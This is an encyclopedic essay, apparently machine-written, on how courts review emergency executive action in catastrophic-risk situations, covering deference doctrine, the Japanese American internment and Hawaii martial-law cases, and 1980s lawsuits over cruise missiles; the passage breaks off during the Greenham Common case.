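# Judicial review of executive action in catastrophic-risk emergencies

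## What courts review in an emergency, and what changes when the danger is catastrophic

Judicial review is the power of courts to decide whether a government has acted within the law. Courts usually review ordinary decisions about permits, benefits, taxes and deportations. In an emergency, they review orders that presidents, ministers and agencies issue in response to a danger, such as orders to detain people, close businesses, seize property or ban travel. They have done this in wartime, under nuclear threat, after terrorist attacks, during the COVID-19 pandemic and, in 2026, over orders aimed at a developer of artificial intelligence.

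In such a case the government's lawyers tell the judge that delay could cost many lives. The claimant, meaning the person or company that sues, answers that the measure is unlawful however bad the danger. The judge usually knows less about the danger than the government does, and may do serious harm by ruling either way. In 2002 a US appeals court heard a challenge to the closing of immigration hearings for people whom the government had detained after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Cole (2003), in *Judging the Next Emergency*, reports what Judge Morton Greenberg told the challengers' lawyer: "We could make a decision here ... and people could die." (David Cole, a law professor at Georgetown, was one of the lawyers on the challengers' side.)

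### Where the power comes from

An emergency power is one that a constitution or statute gives the executive only while an exceptional danger lasts. Judges look to that constitution or statute for the power's limits.

Some of these powers come from the constitution itself. *Judicial Review in Times of Emergency* (Tyler, 2023) notes that the US Constitution contains few of them and gives most of those to Congress, which can declare war and provide for calling out the militia against insurrections and invasions. The Constitution also mentions suspending habeas corpus, the procedure that lets a prisoner make the jailer justify the detention to a judge. South Korea's constitution, by contrast, lets the president declare martial law.

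Far more often, the executive relies on a statute that the legislature passed in advance for a certain kind of danger. In *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), the legal scholar Robert Tsai cites a count of more than 136 US statutes under which a president may assert an emergency. He also counts 31 declared emergencies in force in February 2019, and notes that Congress had never used its power under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to reverse a declaration.

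A legislature can also pass a new statute during the crisis. In September 2008, with banks failing, the US Treasury asked Congress for authority to buy bad mortgage assets. Posner and Vermeule (2009), in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, describe the request as sweeping, with hardly any standards and no judicial review. The act Congress passed about two weeks later gave the Treasury even wider power to buy, but added standards, oversight bodies and some judicial review.

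Last, an executive may claim inherent power, which comes with the office and needs no grant. President Truman did so when he seized the steel mills during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1952, partly because he had bypassed laws Congress had already written for such situations.

### The questions, in order

A court may be unable to hear the case at all, a question lawyers call justiciability. To have standing, a claimant must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a real injury that the court can remedy. A case becomes moot when the measure has lapsed or the government has withdrawn it, as often happens with orders that last a few weeks. Under the political question doctrine, US courts leave some disputes to the elected branches. The Cato Institute's *Not Everything Is an Emergency* records that at least one judge has taken this view of the word "invasion" in the Alien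 Enemies Act of 1798, a law that a president may use only in war or on an invasion or incursion. A legislature may also write an exclusion of review into a statute, removing or narrowing the courts' power over a kind of decision. The 2008 bailout act included a modest exclusion, which shielded the Treasury secretary from injunctions (court orders to stop) over his asset purchases.

These rules can settle a dispute before a court examines the emergency. When President Trump moved $2.5 billion of Pentagon money to a border wall after Congress had refused to pay for it, the Supreme Court let the spending go ahead, 5 to 4, because the challengers probably had no right to sue. Tsai objects that such rules are malleable and recent, and that judges who rely on them may allow action based on a fake crisis. The usual defense of these rules is that a court with no injured person before it is only giving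 advice.

If the court may hear the case, it can ask whether the legal trigger was met, meaning the condition that a law sets for using the power, such as "invasion" or a threat to the life of the nation. US precedent is divided on who decides whether the trigger was met. During the War of 1812, a New York militiaman named Mott ignored a call-up that President Madison had based on a 1795 statute covering both actual invasion and "imminent danger of invasion". Mott refused to pay his fine, lost his goods and sued. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that the authority to decide whether the exigency had arisen "belongs exclusively to the President", and that his decision was conclusive on everyone else.

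Thirty-nine years later, in *Ex parte Milligan*, the Court refused to let the army try a civilian where the ordinary courts were open. It held that martial law "cannot arise from a threatened invasion" and that the necessity had to be "actual and present". The rulings can be reconciled, because the 1795 act expressly covered imminent danger, while the government in *Milligan* was relying on martial law. But lawyers will still cite *Milligan* when they want judges to examine the facts and *Mott* when they don't.

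The conditions that trigger an emergency power can also end. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the Supreme Court's opinion upholding emergency rent control after the First World War and, as Adrian Vermeule recounts in *Holmes on Emergencies* (2008), later wrote the opinion striking it down.

Even in a real emergency, the court may next ask whether the law allows the particular measure taken. When the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG in September 2008, it relied on a Depression-era provision that let it lend to firms other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and few people doubted that the circumstances qualified. The Fed offered AIG up to $85 billion over two years, replaced its chief executive and arranged for a trust to hold 79.9 percent of its stock for the Treasury's benefit. Posner and Vermeule, who generally want courts to defer, concluded that this loan was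 in substance a purchase, and the provision covered only loans. In January 2022, during the pandemic, the Supreme Court similarly blocked a federal vaccine-or-test rule for large employers because the workplace-safety statute did not authorize it.

A measure may comply with the statute and still violate someone's rights. Judges have several tests for this, and the choice of test often decides the case. Under reasonableness review, the most lenient, the court asks whether the law and the evidence could support the decision, not whether it was right. Proportionality, used by courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere, is stricter. The measure must pursue a proper aim, be suitable for it, be no more restrictive than necessary, and do no more harm than good. Under the strictest test in the United States, the government must have a compelling justification and use means narrowly tailored to it. Some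 human-rights treaties also let states formally suspend certain duties during a public emergency, which is called derogation, under conditions that a court may then check.

A court can annul an emergency measure, declare it unlawful but leave it in place for a time, award compensation, or release a prisoner. It can also grant interim relief, a temporary order that halts or preserves the measure until the court decides the case. In a fast emergency, that order may be the only ruling that matters. Officials may not obey. In *Ex parte Merryman* (1861), Chief Justice Taney ordered the army to produce a prisoner. The army refused, then refused to accept service of a contempt order. Taney ruled that President Lincoln had no power to suspend habeas corpus on his own, and Lincoln ignored the ruling.

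The order of the questions makes the claimant's task harder than the government's. A claimant must establish justiciability, win on at least one of trigger, measure or rights, and then obtain an effective remedy. The government can win on justiciability alone, and even if it loses every legal argument, it can keep its measure if the remedy comes too late.

### Deference on law and deference on facts

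At each step the judge must also decide how much to defer to the executive, meaning how far to accept its view of the law or the facts in place of the court's own. LeClercq's *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration* (2022) describes a continuum of deference, with judges at one end who want proof before they overturn an official conclusion and judges at the other who want proof before they accept it.

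A court can defer to the executive on questions of law without deferring on questions of fact, or the reverse. Suppose a president invokes a statute about "invasion" against a smuggling network. The meaning of "invasion" is a question of law, while how many people crossed the border, who sent them and how they were armed are questions of fact. A judge who defers only on facts will accept the government's intelligence report but may still hold that the events it describes are not an invasion. If the judge defers only on law, she will accept the president's broad meaning of the word but want evidence of what happened. Some triggers for emergency powers mix law and fact. "Imminent" is the most troublesome of these because it requires both a forecast and a decision about how soon a danger must be expected to qualify.

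The argument for deference is stronger on facts than on law. The executive employs intelligence officers, epidemiologists and engineers, and judges have no such staff, but judges routinely interpret statutes. US courts nonetheless deferred on law too for forty years under the *Chevron* doctrine, accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Posner and Vermeule thought in 2009 that the doctrine might have led courts to uphold the AIG loan. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

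Commentators still disagree about how much courts should defer to the executive on facts. Tsai would have judges check the facts on which an emergency depends. They would defer by default, but not when there is reason to believe that officials are lying about the emergency or grossly exaggerating it. An honest mistake would not count against the government. The Cato Institute article argues for full, non-deferential review every time a president invokes emergency powers, including review of whether an invasion has happened.

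### What "catastrophic" adds

President George W. Bush signed the White House's *National Security and Homeland Security Presidential Directive* (2007), known as NSPD-51, on how the federal government would keep working through a disaster. It defines a catastrophic emergency as an incident, anywhere in the world, that causes "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" to the US population, infrastructure, environment, economy or government. A financial collapse that killed nobody could therefore qualify. A 2016 successor directive, quoted in FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), kept the definition almost word for word. The definition may have changed since, because President Biden signed another continuity memorandum in January 2025 and a White House order two months later called for a review of all national continuity policies.

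Two limits of this definition matter in court. First, it covers only an incident that has already caused the harm, but the hardest disputes arise before any harm has happened. The useful definition for judicial review therefore also includes an imminent threat of such an incident. Second, the phrase is a planning term. The directive creates no rights enforceable in court, and officials must carry it out consistently with existing law, so it adds no power to detain or seize. Judges rule on whether a statute's trigger was met, not on whether something is a "catastrophic emergency". The planners of 2007 also did not expect courts to shut, and their list of essential functions begins with constitutional government, "including the functioning of the three separate branches".

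Catastrophe strains review through four features, and none of them favors only the government.

Judge Greenberg had irreversible loss in mind. A court can later lift a curfew it wrongly upheld, but it cannot bring back people who died because it wrongly blocked a quarantine. Emergency measures also do irreversible harm. In 1865 a military commission tried eight civilians for conspiracy in Lincoln's assassination. One of the condemned, Mary Surratt, filed a habeas petition overnight, arguing that civilians were entitled to a jury while the courts were open. President Johnson personally intervened to defeat it, and the government hanged her and three others on July 7. The Supreme Court accepted essentially the same argument in *Milligan* the next year.

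The probability of the worst dangers may be low or unknown. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of ten thousand lives, enough to justify very harsh measures. If the true chance is one in a hundred thousand, the expected loss is ten. When nobody can say which figure is closer, a government can defend almost any measure by pointing to the size of the disaster. But a judge who insists on proof that the disaster is likely will strike down precautions against the events that would do the most harm. The executive's own guidance is mixed. NSPD-51 told planners to assume that no warning would come, while the White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy* (2026) calls for risk estimates based on realistic assessments and not on "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The strategy is policy and does not bind courts, but a claimant could fairly quote it.

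Much of the evidence will be secret or highly technical. Justice Story cited the need for secrecy in *Mott*, noting that a president might act on sensitive information. Publishing it could help an enemy, and a judge who misreads technical evidence could block a sound measure. But as Cole points out, claimants cannot answer evidence they cannot see, and without their answer a court cannot tell whether the government has been candid. In *Korematsu* (1944), the executive hid its own doubts about the danger it used to justify the wartime removal of Japanese Americans. Expertise can also be missing even when the government claims it. LeClercq found that US agencies carried out many pandemic measures on presidential orders, not necessarily on their own expert judgment.

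Finally, there may be only hours to act. Story wanted "prompt and unhesitating obedience" to a military command, and no court can hold a full hearing before a missile lands or a pathogen leaves a city. Haste also means officials decide when they know least and are most afraid. The lack of time is a strong reason to let them act before a judge has ruled, but a much weaker reason to prevent judicial review the following week, and weaker still if the measure is in force a year later.

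### Three positions on what courts should do

*Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) defends the accommodation view, on which the Constitution should relax in an emergency and judges are right to defer, as they mostly have. It contrasts this with a strict view, on which constitutional rules stay the same and courts go on balancing liberty against security. Posner and Vermeule developed their argument in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). According to a summary on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, they argue that the executive is on average better than courts or legislatures at security decisions and can act faster, and that when it errs there is little reason to expect judges' corrections to improve matters. The argument depends mostly on this last claim. Posner and Vermeule can accept that governments make terrible mistakes in emergencies, so critics have to show that judges,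 with less information and less time, would make fewer.

Critics do offer reasons to think so, and *Accommodating Emergencies* describes two of them in order to rebut them. Accommodation may do institutional damage that outlasts the danger, and fear may make policy worse during the emergency. If fear distorts executive judgment more than judicial judgment, the comparison becomes more favorable to the courts. Cole gives some grounds for doubting that judges are calmer. They belong to the government and rally to it like everyone else, and they feel ill-equipped to assess security claims. They also worry that a president will defy them, and they dread issuing a ruling that gets people killed.

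The second position is that courts should hold the executive to law throughout an emergency. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, whose work LeClercq cites, objects that judges "blindly defer to the executive" in crises. According to LeClercq, he argues that deferential review lets judges temporarily suspend the rule of law so that they can reinforce it after the emergency. Cole defends the position more pragmatically, arguing that courts protect liberty poorly in a crisis but the political process does worse, especially for noncitizens, who are often the targets and cannot vote.

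Tyler, a law professor at Berkeley, considers five models for courts in an emergency: deferring to the government, declining to review at all, treating different kinds of emergency differently, giving advice, and business as usual. She argues for the last because people may disagree about whether an emergency exists, modern emergencies have no clear beginning or end, and history suggests that officials in a crisis overreact and are not always open with judges. She also thinks normal judicial review is unlikely to cause disaster. A catastrophic case challenges her view most on this point, since past emergencies that a country survived are weak evidence about dangers it might not survive. Courts that carry on as usual would still consider the danger, because ordinary tests already count a grave threat as a strong justification. Tyler and the accommodationists therefore differ mainly over whether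 judges should weigh the danger themselves or accept the government's assessment.

Oren Gross takes the third position in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He agrees that courts do badly in crises and thinks that some threats will lead officials to break the law whatever judges rule. Rather than stretch the law to cover what officials do, he would have them break it openly, admit it, and ask the public for ratification afterwards, at the risk of punishment if the public refuses. Judges then wouldn't have to make mass detention constitutional in an opinion that later governments could cite. Cole calls the proposal fundamentally misguided. He argues that it overlooks what courts have done over time to constrain emergency powers, and that the political process would almost certainly protect individual rights even less than courts have. Gross's proposal also depends on officials admitting illegal acts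 that they could hide, and on a functioning public and legislature, which may not exist after a catastrophe.

### Do rulings after one crisis constrain the next?

Much of the disagreement is about whether courts limit emergency power over the long run. Cole argues that they do, though he accepts that challengers usually lose while a crisis is at its height. Emergency measures tend to outlast the emergency, and litigation is slow, so judges often reach the question after passions have cooled. Unlike politicians, judges must give written reasons, and those reasons bind later courts. The Supreme Court decided *Milligan* after the Civil War had ended. Courts readily punished speech advocating illegal action during the First World War, but such speech now has strong constitutional protection. In Cole's view, some of the measures governments used in earlier crises are therefore already barred when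 a new one begins.

The record gives Cole's claim only mixed support. Tyler finds that courts have more often than not accepted the argument that the Constitution means less in wartime, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Milligan*. She opens her article with Justice Scalia's 2014 remark that *Korematsu* was wrong, "but you are kidding yourself" if you think it will not happen again. Vermeule, in *Holmes on Emergencies*, describes a "common law cycle" in which courts first defer and later reassert themselves. This cycle fits Cole's claim if each turn leaves the executive with less room than the last, but it also fits a pattern in which courts announce noble principles after every war and drop them at the start of the next. Vermeule sees merit in Holmes's approach because it would speed up the cycle, so that courts return to the question sooner.

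The cases can help distinguish these readings. If Cole is right, we should find governments that gave up a measure because of an earlier ruling, or judges who relied on such a ruling to stop a measure while the danger continued. A later opinion that only condemns an earlier one is much weaker evidence. His mechanism also depends on a similar emergency happening again. Wars and terrorist attacks recur, and so do the detentions that follow them. But a new kind of catastrophe may arrive with no earlier ruling to apply, and if it is bad enough, there may be no calmer period in which a court could write one.

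## Internment and martial law in the United States, 1941–1946

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, the ruling in *Ex parte Milligan* against military trials of civilians was seventy-five years old. In Hawaii, then a US territory, the army closed the courts within a day and tried civilians before its own tribunals. On the West Coast, it removed everyone of Japanese descent, most of them US citizens, and a civilian agency held them in inland camps. The Supreme Court eventually ruled against the tribunals. It upheld the removal but freed a woman whom the government admitted was loyal. These rulings depended largely on how much the judges required the army to prove.

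### Removal from the West Coast

President Roosevelt's Executive Order 9066 of February 19, 1942, let military commanders exclude "any or all persons" from areas they chose. The order named no ethnic group, but Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the Army in the western states, used it against people of Japanese ancestry. He confined them to their homes from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m., and from late March he issued 108 orders removing them from the coast, district by district. Congress had made disobeying such orders a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Families reported to guarded "assembly centers," and most went on to "relocation centers" run by the new War Relocation Authority.

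Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, defied both the curfew and the order to report. Because his sentences ran concurrently, the Supreme Court needed to uphold only one conviction, and in June 1943 it unanimously upheld the one for breaking curfew. Chief Justice Harlan Stone asked only whether the military had a "reasonable basis" for the curfew. He accepted its judgment that the Japanese American population included disloyal people whose number nobody could quickly establish. According to FindLaw's *Korematsu v. United States Case Summary*, Stone argued that residents with "ethnic affiliations with an invading enemy" might be more dangerous than others. He said the Court was ruling only on the curfew.

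Eighteen months later, in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to extend the same reasoning to removal. Fred Korematsu, an American-born citizen whose loyalty nobody questioned, had stayed in his home city of San Leandro, California, after DeWitt ordered people of Japanese descent out. A federal judge convicted him and put him on probation, but the army took him into custody anyway.

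Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that legal restrictions on a single racial group were "immediately suspect" and that courts must apply "the most rigid scrutiny" to them. He then accepted the army's main claims without evidence that any court had tested. The army claimed that the coast was still in danger of invasion in May 1942, that an unknown number of Japanese Americans were disloyal, and that it could not separate them from the loyal in time. The evidence Black did cite came from after the removal, when about five thousand citizens refused to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States and several thousand people asked to go to Japan. He did not consider whether being forced from their homes had affected these responses. He ended by refusing to judge the army with "the calm perspective of hindsight", although he had relied on this later evidence to support its claims.

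Black also declined to rule on detention in the camps. Korematsu's crime was staying in the area, so the Court ruled only on exclusion. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, thought it unrealistic to separate the two. He argued that one order had forbidden Korematsu to leave the area and a later one forbade him to remain, so the only lawful place for him was an assembly center. Black answered that the later order had replaced the earlier one.

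The Court also had a detention case before it that same day. Mitsuye Endo, a citizen whom the army had removed from Sacramento, had petitioned for habeas corpus in July 1942. By the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Ex Parte Mitsuye Endo* (1944), the government conceded that she was loyal and law-abiding. It still claimed the power to detain her until she met its conditions for leaving, which could include an approved job or home in a town where "community sentiment" was favorable. The government argued that it needed this power to resettle people in an orderly way.

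The justices unanimously ordered Mitsuye Endo's unconditional release. Justice William O. Douglas did not rule on whether the detention was constitutional. Neither the executive orders nor the act of Congress mentioned detention, so he reasoned that any power to detain had to be implied and could extend no further than the program's purpose of preventing espionage and sabotage. A loyal citizen, he wrote, "is by definition not a spy or a saboteur." He explained that judges "must assume" the president and Congress had wanted to accommodate liberty as far as the war allowed (Supreme Court Historical Society, 2026).

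That assumption was generous to the president, whose administration had run the camps for more than two years. It also let the justices free Endo without deciding whether the government could constitutionally imprison citizens for their ancestry. The ruling covered only people whose loyalty the government conceded, but it affected policy while the country was still at war. On December 17, 1944, the day before the Court ruled, the army announced that it would end the mass exclusion. The timing suggests that officials expected to lose. A commission that Congress created in 1980 found that months earlier, officials had already seen no military reason for the exclusion, and that Roosevelt had put off ending it until after the November election.

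### Two ways to dissent

Justice Frank Murphy would have reviewed the army's claim and rejected it. He accepted that courts owe military commanders great respect and that fear of invasion in the spring of 1942 was real. He asked whether the measure was reasonably related to a danger too immediate for ordinary legal process. Removing everyone of Japanese descent could meet that test only if ancestry itself made a person likely to help Japan, and he found no reliable evidence that it did.

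Murphy relied mostly on DeWitt's final report, which the War Department had published in January 1944. In it DeWitt called Japanese Americans members of "an enemy race" and treated the absence of sabotage as a "disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage would come. Murphy pointed out that by this reasoning nothing Japanese Americans did could have cleared them. He also doubted that there had been no time for individual hearings, since nearly four months had passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and almost eleven before the last person was removed. He noted that Britain had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents in six months at the start of its war and had interned 2,000.

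Justice Robert Jackson did not think courts could do what Murphy proposed. No court had heard any evidence on military necessity, he wrote, so the majority had accepted DeWitt's "own unsworn, self-serving statement". He expected the same whenever judges tried to review a military order, because commanders act on information they cannot disclose. He would not have interfered with the army, but he would not have let a civilian court convict Korematsu for disobeying its order.

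In his *Korematsu* dissent, Justice Jackson objected to the precedent the Court would set by upholding the order. He argued that a military order seldom outlasts the emergency and can be revoked by the next commander, but a judicial opinion that declares the order constitutional creates a rule that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need. He pointed to *Hirabayashi*, in which the justices had taken care to approve only a curfew, and which the majority now cited to support removing people from their homes.

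Jackson admitted a weakness in his position. If judges neither examine the army's reasons nor stop its actions, people like Korematsu avoid a criminal record but can still end up in a camp. He thought the main check on military power had to be the political judgment of contemporaries and the moral judgment of history. The political check worked slowly in this case, as Congress did not apologize and authorize compensation for surviving internees until 1988, and the first payments followed in 1990.

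### Military rule in Hawaii

Hawaii's governor declared martial law and suspended habeas corpus on the day of the Pearl Harbor attack, under a statute that allowed both in case of invasion or "imminent danger thereof". Roosevelt approved by radio, but officials in Washington did not receive the proclamation's text until 1943. The commanding general named himself military governor. His tribunals could try civilians for any crime without following the ordinary rules of evidence, and could impose the death penalty. The Judiciary History Center's *Martial Law in Hawaii* describes how a tribunal sentenced a Maui man to death for murdering his wife and Roosevelt commuted the sentence to life imprisonment.

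The army also directly resisted judicial review. In August 1943 a federal judge in Honolulu, Delbert Metzger, ordered the commanding general, Robert Richardson, to bring two detainees to court, and fined him for contempt when he refused. Richardson responded with an order that forbade judges to accept habeas petitions and threatened violators with military punishment. The army eventually released the two men, which ended the case.

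The two prisoners whose cases reached the Supreme Court had no connection with espionage. Military police arrested Harry White, a Honolulu stockbroker, in August 1942 for embezzling stock. A military tribunal refused him a jury and extra time to prepare, and five days after his arrest it sentenced him to five years in prison, later cut to four. Lloyd Duncan, a civilian shipfitter at the navy yard, fought with two Marine sentries in February 1944 and was sentenced to six months. By then the bars, schools and movie theaters had reopened, and civilian juries were hearing most other criminal cases.

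*Milligan* supplied the test for whether the army could try civilians. In 1864 a military commission had sentenced Lambdin Milligan, a civilian in Indiana, to hang for conspiring against the Union. As Tyler recounts, the government argued that the Bill of Rights contained only "peace provisions", which did not apply in war. The justices disagreed. They held that the military could try civilians only where war had actually closed the courts, and only until the courts could reopen, a condition that a court could check.

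The army itself had ordered Hawaii's courts closed, so the question became whether they could have worked if the army had let them. In 1944, while martial law was still in force, two federal judges in Honolulu held separate trials, Metzger in Duncan's case and J. Frank McLaughlin in White's. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, and General Richardson testified that the islands remained in danger. The governor and the chief justice of Hawaii testified that civilian trials would have been safe. Both judges found that only military orders had ever kept the courts from functioning, and each ordered the prisoner's release. An appeals court reversed both decisions.

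In *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed again, by six votes to two, with Jackson taking no part. Black, who had written the opinion siding with the army in *Korematsu*, wrote the majority opinion against it. Like Douglas in *Endo*, he decided the case by interpreting the statute, holding that Congress had not meant to let the army replace the courts when it allowed "martial law" in Hawaii. He left aside occupied territory, curfews, and places so dangerous that the army had to evacuate civilians. Only Murphy relied on *Milligan* as a constitutional rule. Stone wrote that trying the two men in a civilian court would have endangered the public no more than letting crowds gather in saloons.

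Race was central to the army's case here too. The Densho Encyclopedia's *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* notes that White and Duncan were both white, but that the military said it needed the tribunals for protection against Japanese Americans. Japanese Americans made up about a third of Hawaii's civilian population, and the army never removed them as a group, even though the islands were far nearer the fighting than California. This weakens DeWitt's claim that removal was necessary but doesn't disprove it, because martial law gave the army in Hawaii controls that DeWitt lacked.

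Justice Harold Burton, dissenting with Justice Felix Frankfurter, believed the Court would not and should not have ordered White's release in August 1942, when Japanese forces held part of the Aleutian Islands and American troops had only just landed on Guadalcanal. He also believed the Court would have struggled to enforce such an order.

| Case | What the claimant challenged | Supreme Court ruling | State of the measure at the ruling |
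|---|---|---|---|
| *Hirabayashi* | Conviction for breaking curfew in 1942 | June 21, 1943 | Exclusion in force |
| *Korematsu* | Conviction for remaining at home in May 1942 | December 18, 1944 | Army had announced its end the day before |
| *Endo* | Detention; petition filed July 1942 | December 18, 1944 | Army had announced its end the day before |
| *Duncan* | Military trials of August 1942 and March 1944 | February 25, 1946 | Martial law over since October 24, 1944 |

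The Supreme Court decided *Duncan* sixteen months after martial law ended and six months after Japan surrendered, so *Milligan* did not stop military trials in Hawaii while the army still wanted them. Two judges ruled against the trials while they were still going on, but an appeals court reversed both rulings. Burton's question concerns 1942, however, and Duncan was tried in March 1944, when denying him a civilian jury for a fistfight was much harder to defend. American and British judges have since ruled against governments earlier in an emergency, as in the steel seizure case of 1952 and the British detention ruling of 2004.

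### What the government's lawyers knew

Two of the lawyers on the government's brief in *Korematsu*, Edward Ennis and John Burling, believed parts of the army's case were false. In April 1943, before the argument in *Hirabayashi*, Ennis, who ran the Justice Department unit responsible for enemy aliens, told Solicitor General Charles Fahy, who represented the government in the Supreme Court, about a report by Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer who knew the Japanese American community well. Ringle thought only a small share of Japanese Americans were dangerous, that the authorities already knew who most of them were, and that the government should judge people individually. Ennis warned Fahy that keeping this from the Court "might approximate the suppression of evidence," but Fahy did not tell the justices.

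DeWitt's final report originally stated that lack of time was not the reason for removing everyone, because no amount of time would have allowed the army to tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones. This contradicted the government's argument in *Hirabayashi*, which depended on urgency. War Department officials had the passage rewritten, ordered the first version destroyed and kept it from the Justice Department. The published version, dated June 1943, described time as "of the essence".

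The report also implied that Japanese Americans had signaled to enemy ships by radio and lights. In early 1944 the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission told the Justice Department that their investigations did not support this claim. Burling drafted a footnote for the *Korematsu* brief warning the Court that the department had information contradicting the report. The War Department objected, and the footnote that reached the justices said only that the government relied on the report for facts stated in the brief.

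In the early 1980s, the legal historian Peter Irons found the Justice Department memos, and Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher who had been interned, found a surviving copy of the original report in the National Archives. Lawyers used these documents to reopen the convictions through *coram nobis*, a rare procedure for correcting a fundamental error after a sentence is over. In November 1983 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel threw out Korematsu's conviction, later explaining that the government had knowingly withheld relevant information from the courts. An appeals court cleared Hirabayashi in 1987, concluding that the suppressed evidence would probably have changed the Supreme Court's reasoning. The government did not take either case to the Supreme Court, so the 1940s opinions remained in place.

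In May 2011 Neal Katyal, then acting solicitor general, published what he called a confession of error, acknowledging that Fahy had not told the Court about Ringle's report or the findings that discredited the radio allegations. Fahy's defenders point out that Ringle was giving his own opinion, not the Navy's official position. This defense is weaker for the radio allegations, which the responsible agencies had investigated.

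### Could the justices have known better?

Defenders of the *Korematsu* majority usually argue that judges in 1944 had no means of checking the army's account. The withheld documents partly support this. The justices did not know that the FBI had found no basis for the radio story, or that DeWitt had originally denied that time was the problem. Black's opinion ends by relying on the claim that "time was short", and the government had altered the record on that point.

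But three justices reached the opposite result on the same record. Murphy needed only a published report, DeWitt's public testimony to Congress and the dates of events. He noticed that the report hinted at illegal signaling without proving it, and he suspected that the FBI had the problem under control. Even Ringle's views were public, since *Harper's* had published them in 1942 under the byline of an anonymous intelligence officer. The majority had no proof that the army was right or wrong, and the documents do not excuse its failure to ask for proof that the army was right.

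Disclosure might not have changed the result. A court that asks only whether the army's judgment was "unfounded" can accept that judgment while knowing that a naval officer disagreed. Black seems to have been confident in the decision. Root, in *What the Japanese Internment Case Teaches About Judicial Deference to Presidential Power*, cites an interview shortly before Black's death in 1971 in which he maintained that Roosevelt and the Court had both been right. The documents had not yet come to light.

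The evidence does more to weaken the general argument for deference. That argument assumes that the executive knows more than judges and reports what it knows. In these cases the executive did know more, but its own information contradicted what it told the Court. Jackson's view that judges have no alternative to accepting a commander's word also seems too strong, because in the Hawaii litigation commanders testified in open court during the war. This worked partly because the trial judges had to decide whether courts could function, a question on which judges are not at a disadvantage, rather than estimate how many spies there were.

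### What became of the precedent

Jackson's warning came true in a limited sense, because the holding in *Korematsu* stood for more than seventy years and any government could cite it. The Supreme Court did not rely on it to approve another mass internment. The opinion's most influential sentence was the one about "rigid scrutiny", which later justices cited when striking down racial laws, including, in 1967, a ban on interracial marriage.

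In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) the Court upheld, by five votes to four, President Trump's restrictions on entry from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared the ruling to *Korematsu* in her dissent. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the comparison. He distinguished the forced relocation of citizens because of their race from a policy on admitting foreigners that was neutral on its face. He also declared that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and, borrowing Jackson's words, had "no place in law under the Constitution". Lawyers disagree about whether this formally overruled the case, because the dispute over entry did not depend on it. Roberts condemned the racial detention but did not discuss the *Korematsu* majority's readiness to accept the army's facts, which was part of Sotomayor's complaint. She wrote that in 2018, as in 1944,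 the government had been unwilling to reveal its own intelligence agencies' views of the danger.

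## Nuclear weapons in court: claims that the government is risking catastrophe

In the wartime cases, the government claimed that a danger existed and the claimants disputed it. In the nuclear cases of the 1980s, the claimants argued that the government's own weapons policy was creating the danger. Judges set aside their forecasts before any trial, whereas the US Supreme Court had accepted General DeWitt's forecast in 1944 without testing it.

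### Cruise missiles over Canada

In July 1983 the Canadian government agreed to let the United States test cruise missiles in Canada. These small pilotless jets fly low enough to delay detection by radar. A disarmament group called Operation Dismantle sued under section 7 of the year-old Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects "life, liberty and security of the person" (Young 2010, *Operation Dismantle v. The Queen*). The group argued that the new missile raised the risk of nuclear war and made Canada a more likely target (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Operation Dismantle Case*).

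The government asked the court to strike out the claim, which would end the case before anyone gave evidence. According to the Peace Calendar, a peace-movement newspaper, the government's lawyers called the allegations "frivolous and vexatious" and argued that courts could not review a cabinet decision. Justice Alex Cattanach refused the request after a one-day hearing in September 1983. The Federal Court of Appeal (1983) overturned his ruling in November, and the group appealed. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Operation Dismantle Inc., et al. v. Her Majesty the Queen, et al* docket, the judges turned down a motion for a stay in February 1985, less than three months before they decided the appeal.

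On May 9, 1985, all six judges agreed that the Charter binds the cabinet, even on defense and foreign policy, and that courts can enforce it. They also agreed that Operation Dismantle should lose, but for two different reasons.

Chief Justice Brian Dickson wrote for five of the judges. On a motion to strike, a court normally assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, but Dickson held that this rule does not cover allegations that nobody could ever prove. The alleged harm depended on how foreign governments would react to the tests, and they might respond by building more weapons or by negotiating. Silva, writing in *Peace Magazine*, quotes his conclusion that a court could not, "even with the best available evidence, ... do more than speculate" about whether the tests made nuclear war more likely.

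Justice Bertha Wilson was willing to assume that the tests did raise the risk. She still found no breach of section 7, because governments make many decisions that put the whole population in more danger. If section 7 prohibited all of them, Canada could never lawfully go to war. Under her reasoning, a claimant would lose even with excellent evidence of increased risk, while Dickson's leaves room for a case in which the causal chain is shorter and does not depend on how foreign governments react.

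In 2010 the Supreme Court of Canada relied on the ruling that the cabinet is subject to review. It declared that Canadian officials had violated the rights of Omar Khadr, a Canadian prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, by questioning him there, but it left the government to choose the remedy.

### Greenham Common and the political question doctrine

The United States planned to station ninety-six cruise missiles at an air base at Greenham Common, about sixty miles west of London. British women who lived within a hundred miles of the base sued in New York in November 1983, together with an American living in London and two members of Congress. They argued that the missiles made nuclear war more likely. The United States was already willing to use nuclear weapons first if an enemy attacked a NATO country, and they argued that accurate, hard-to-detect missiles would make this practical. They also argued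 that the Soviet Union might strike the missiles before anyone could launch them. The women also feared an accidental explosion at the base.

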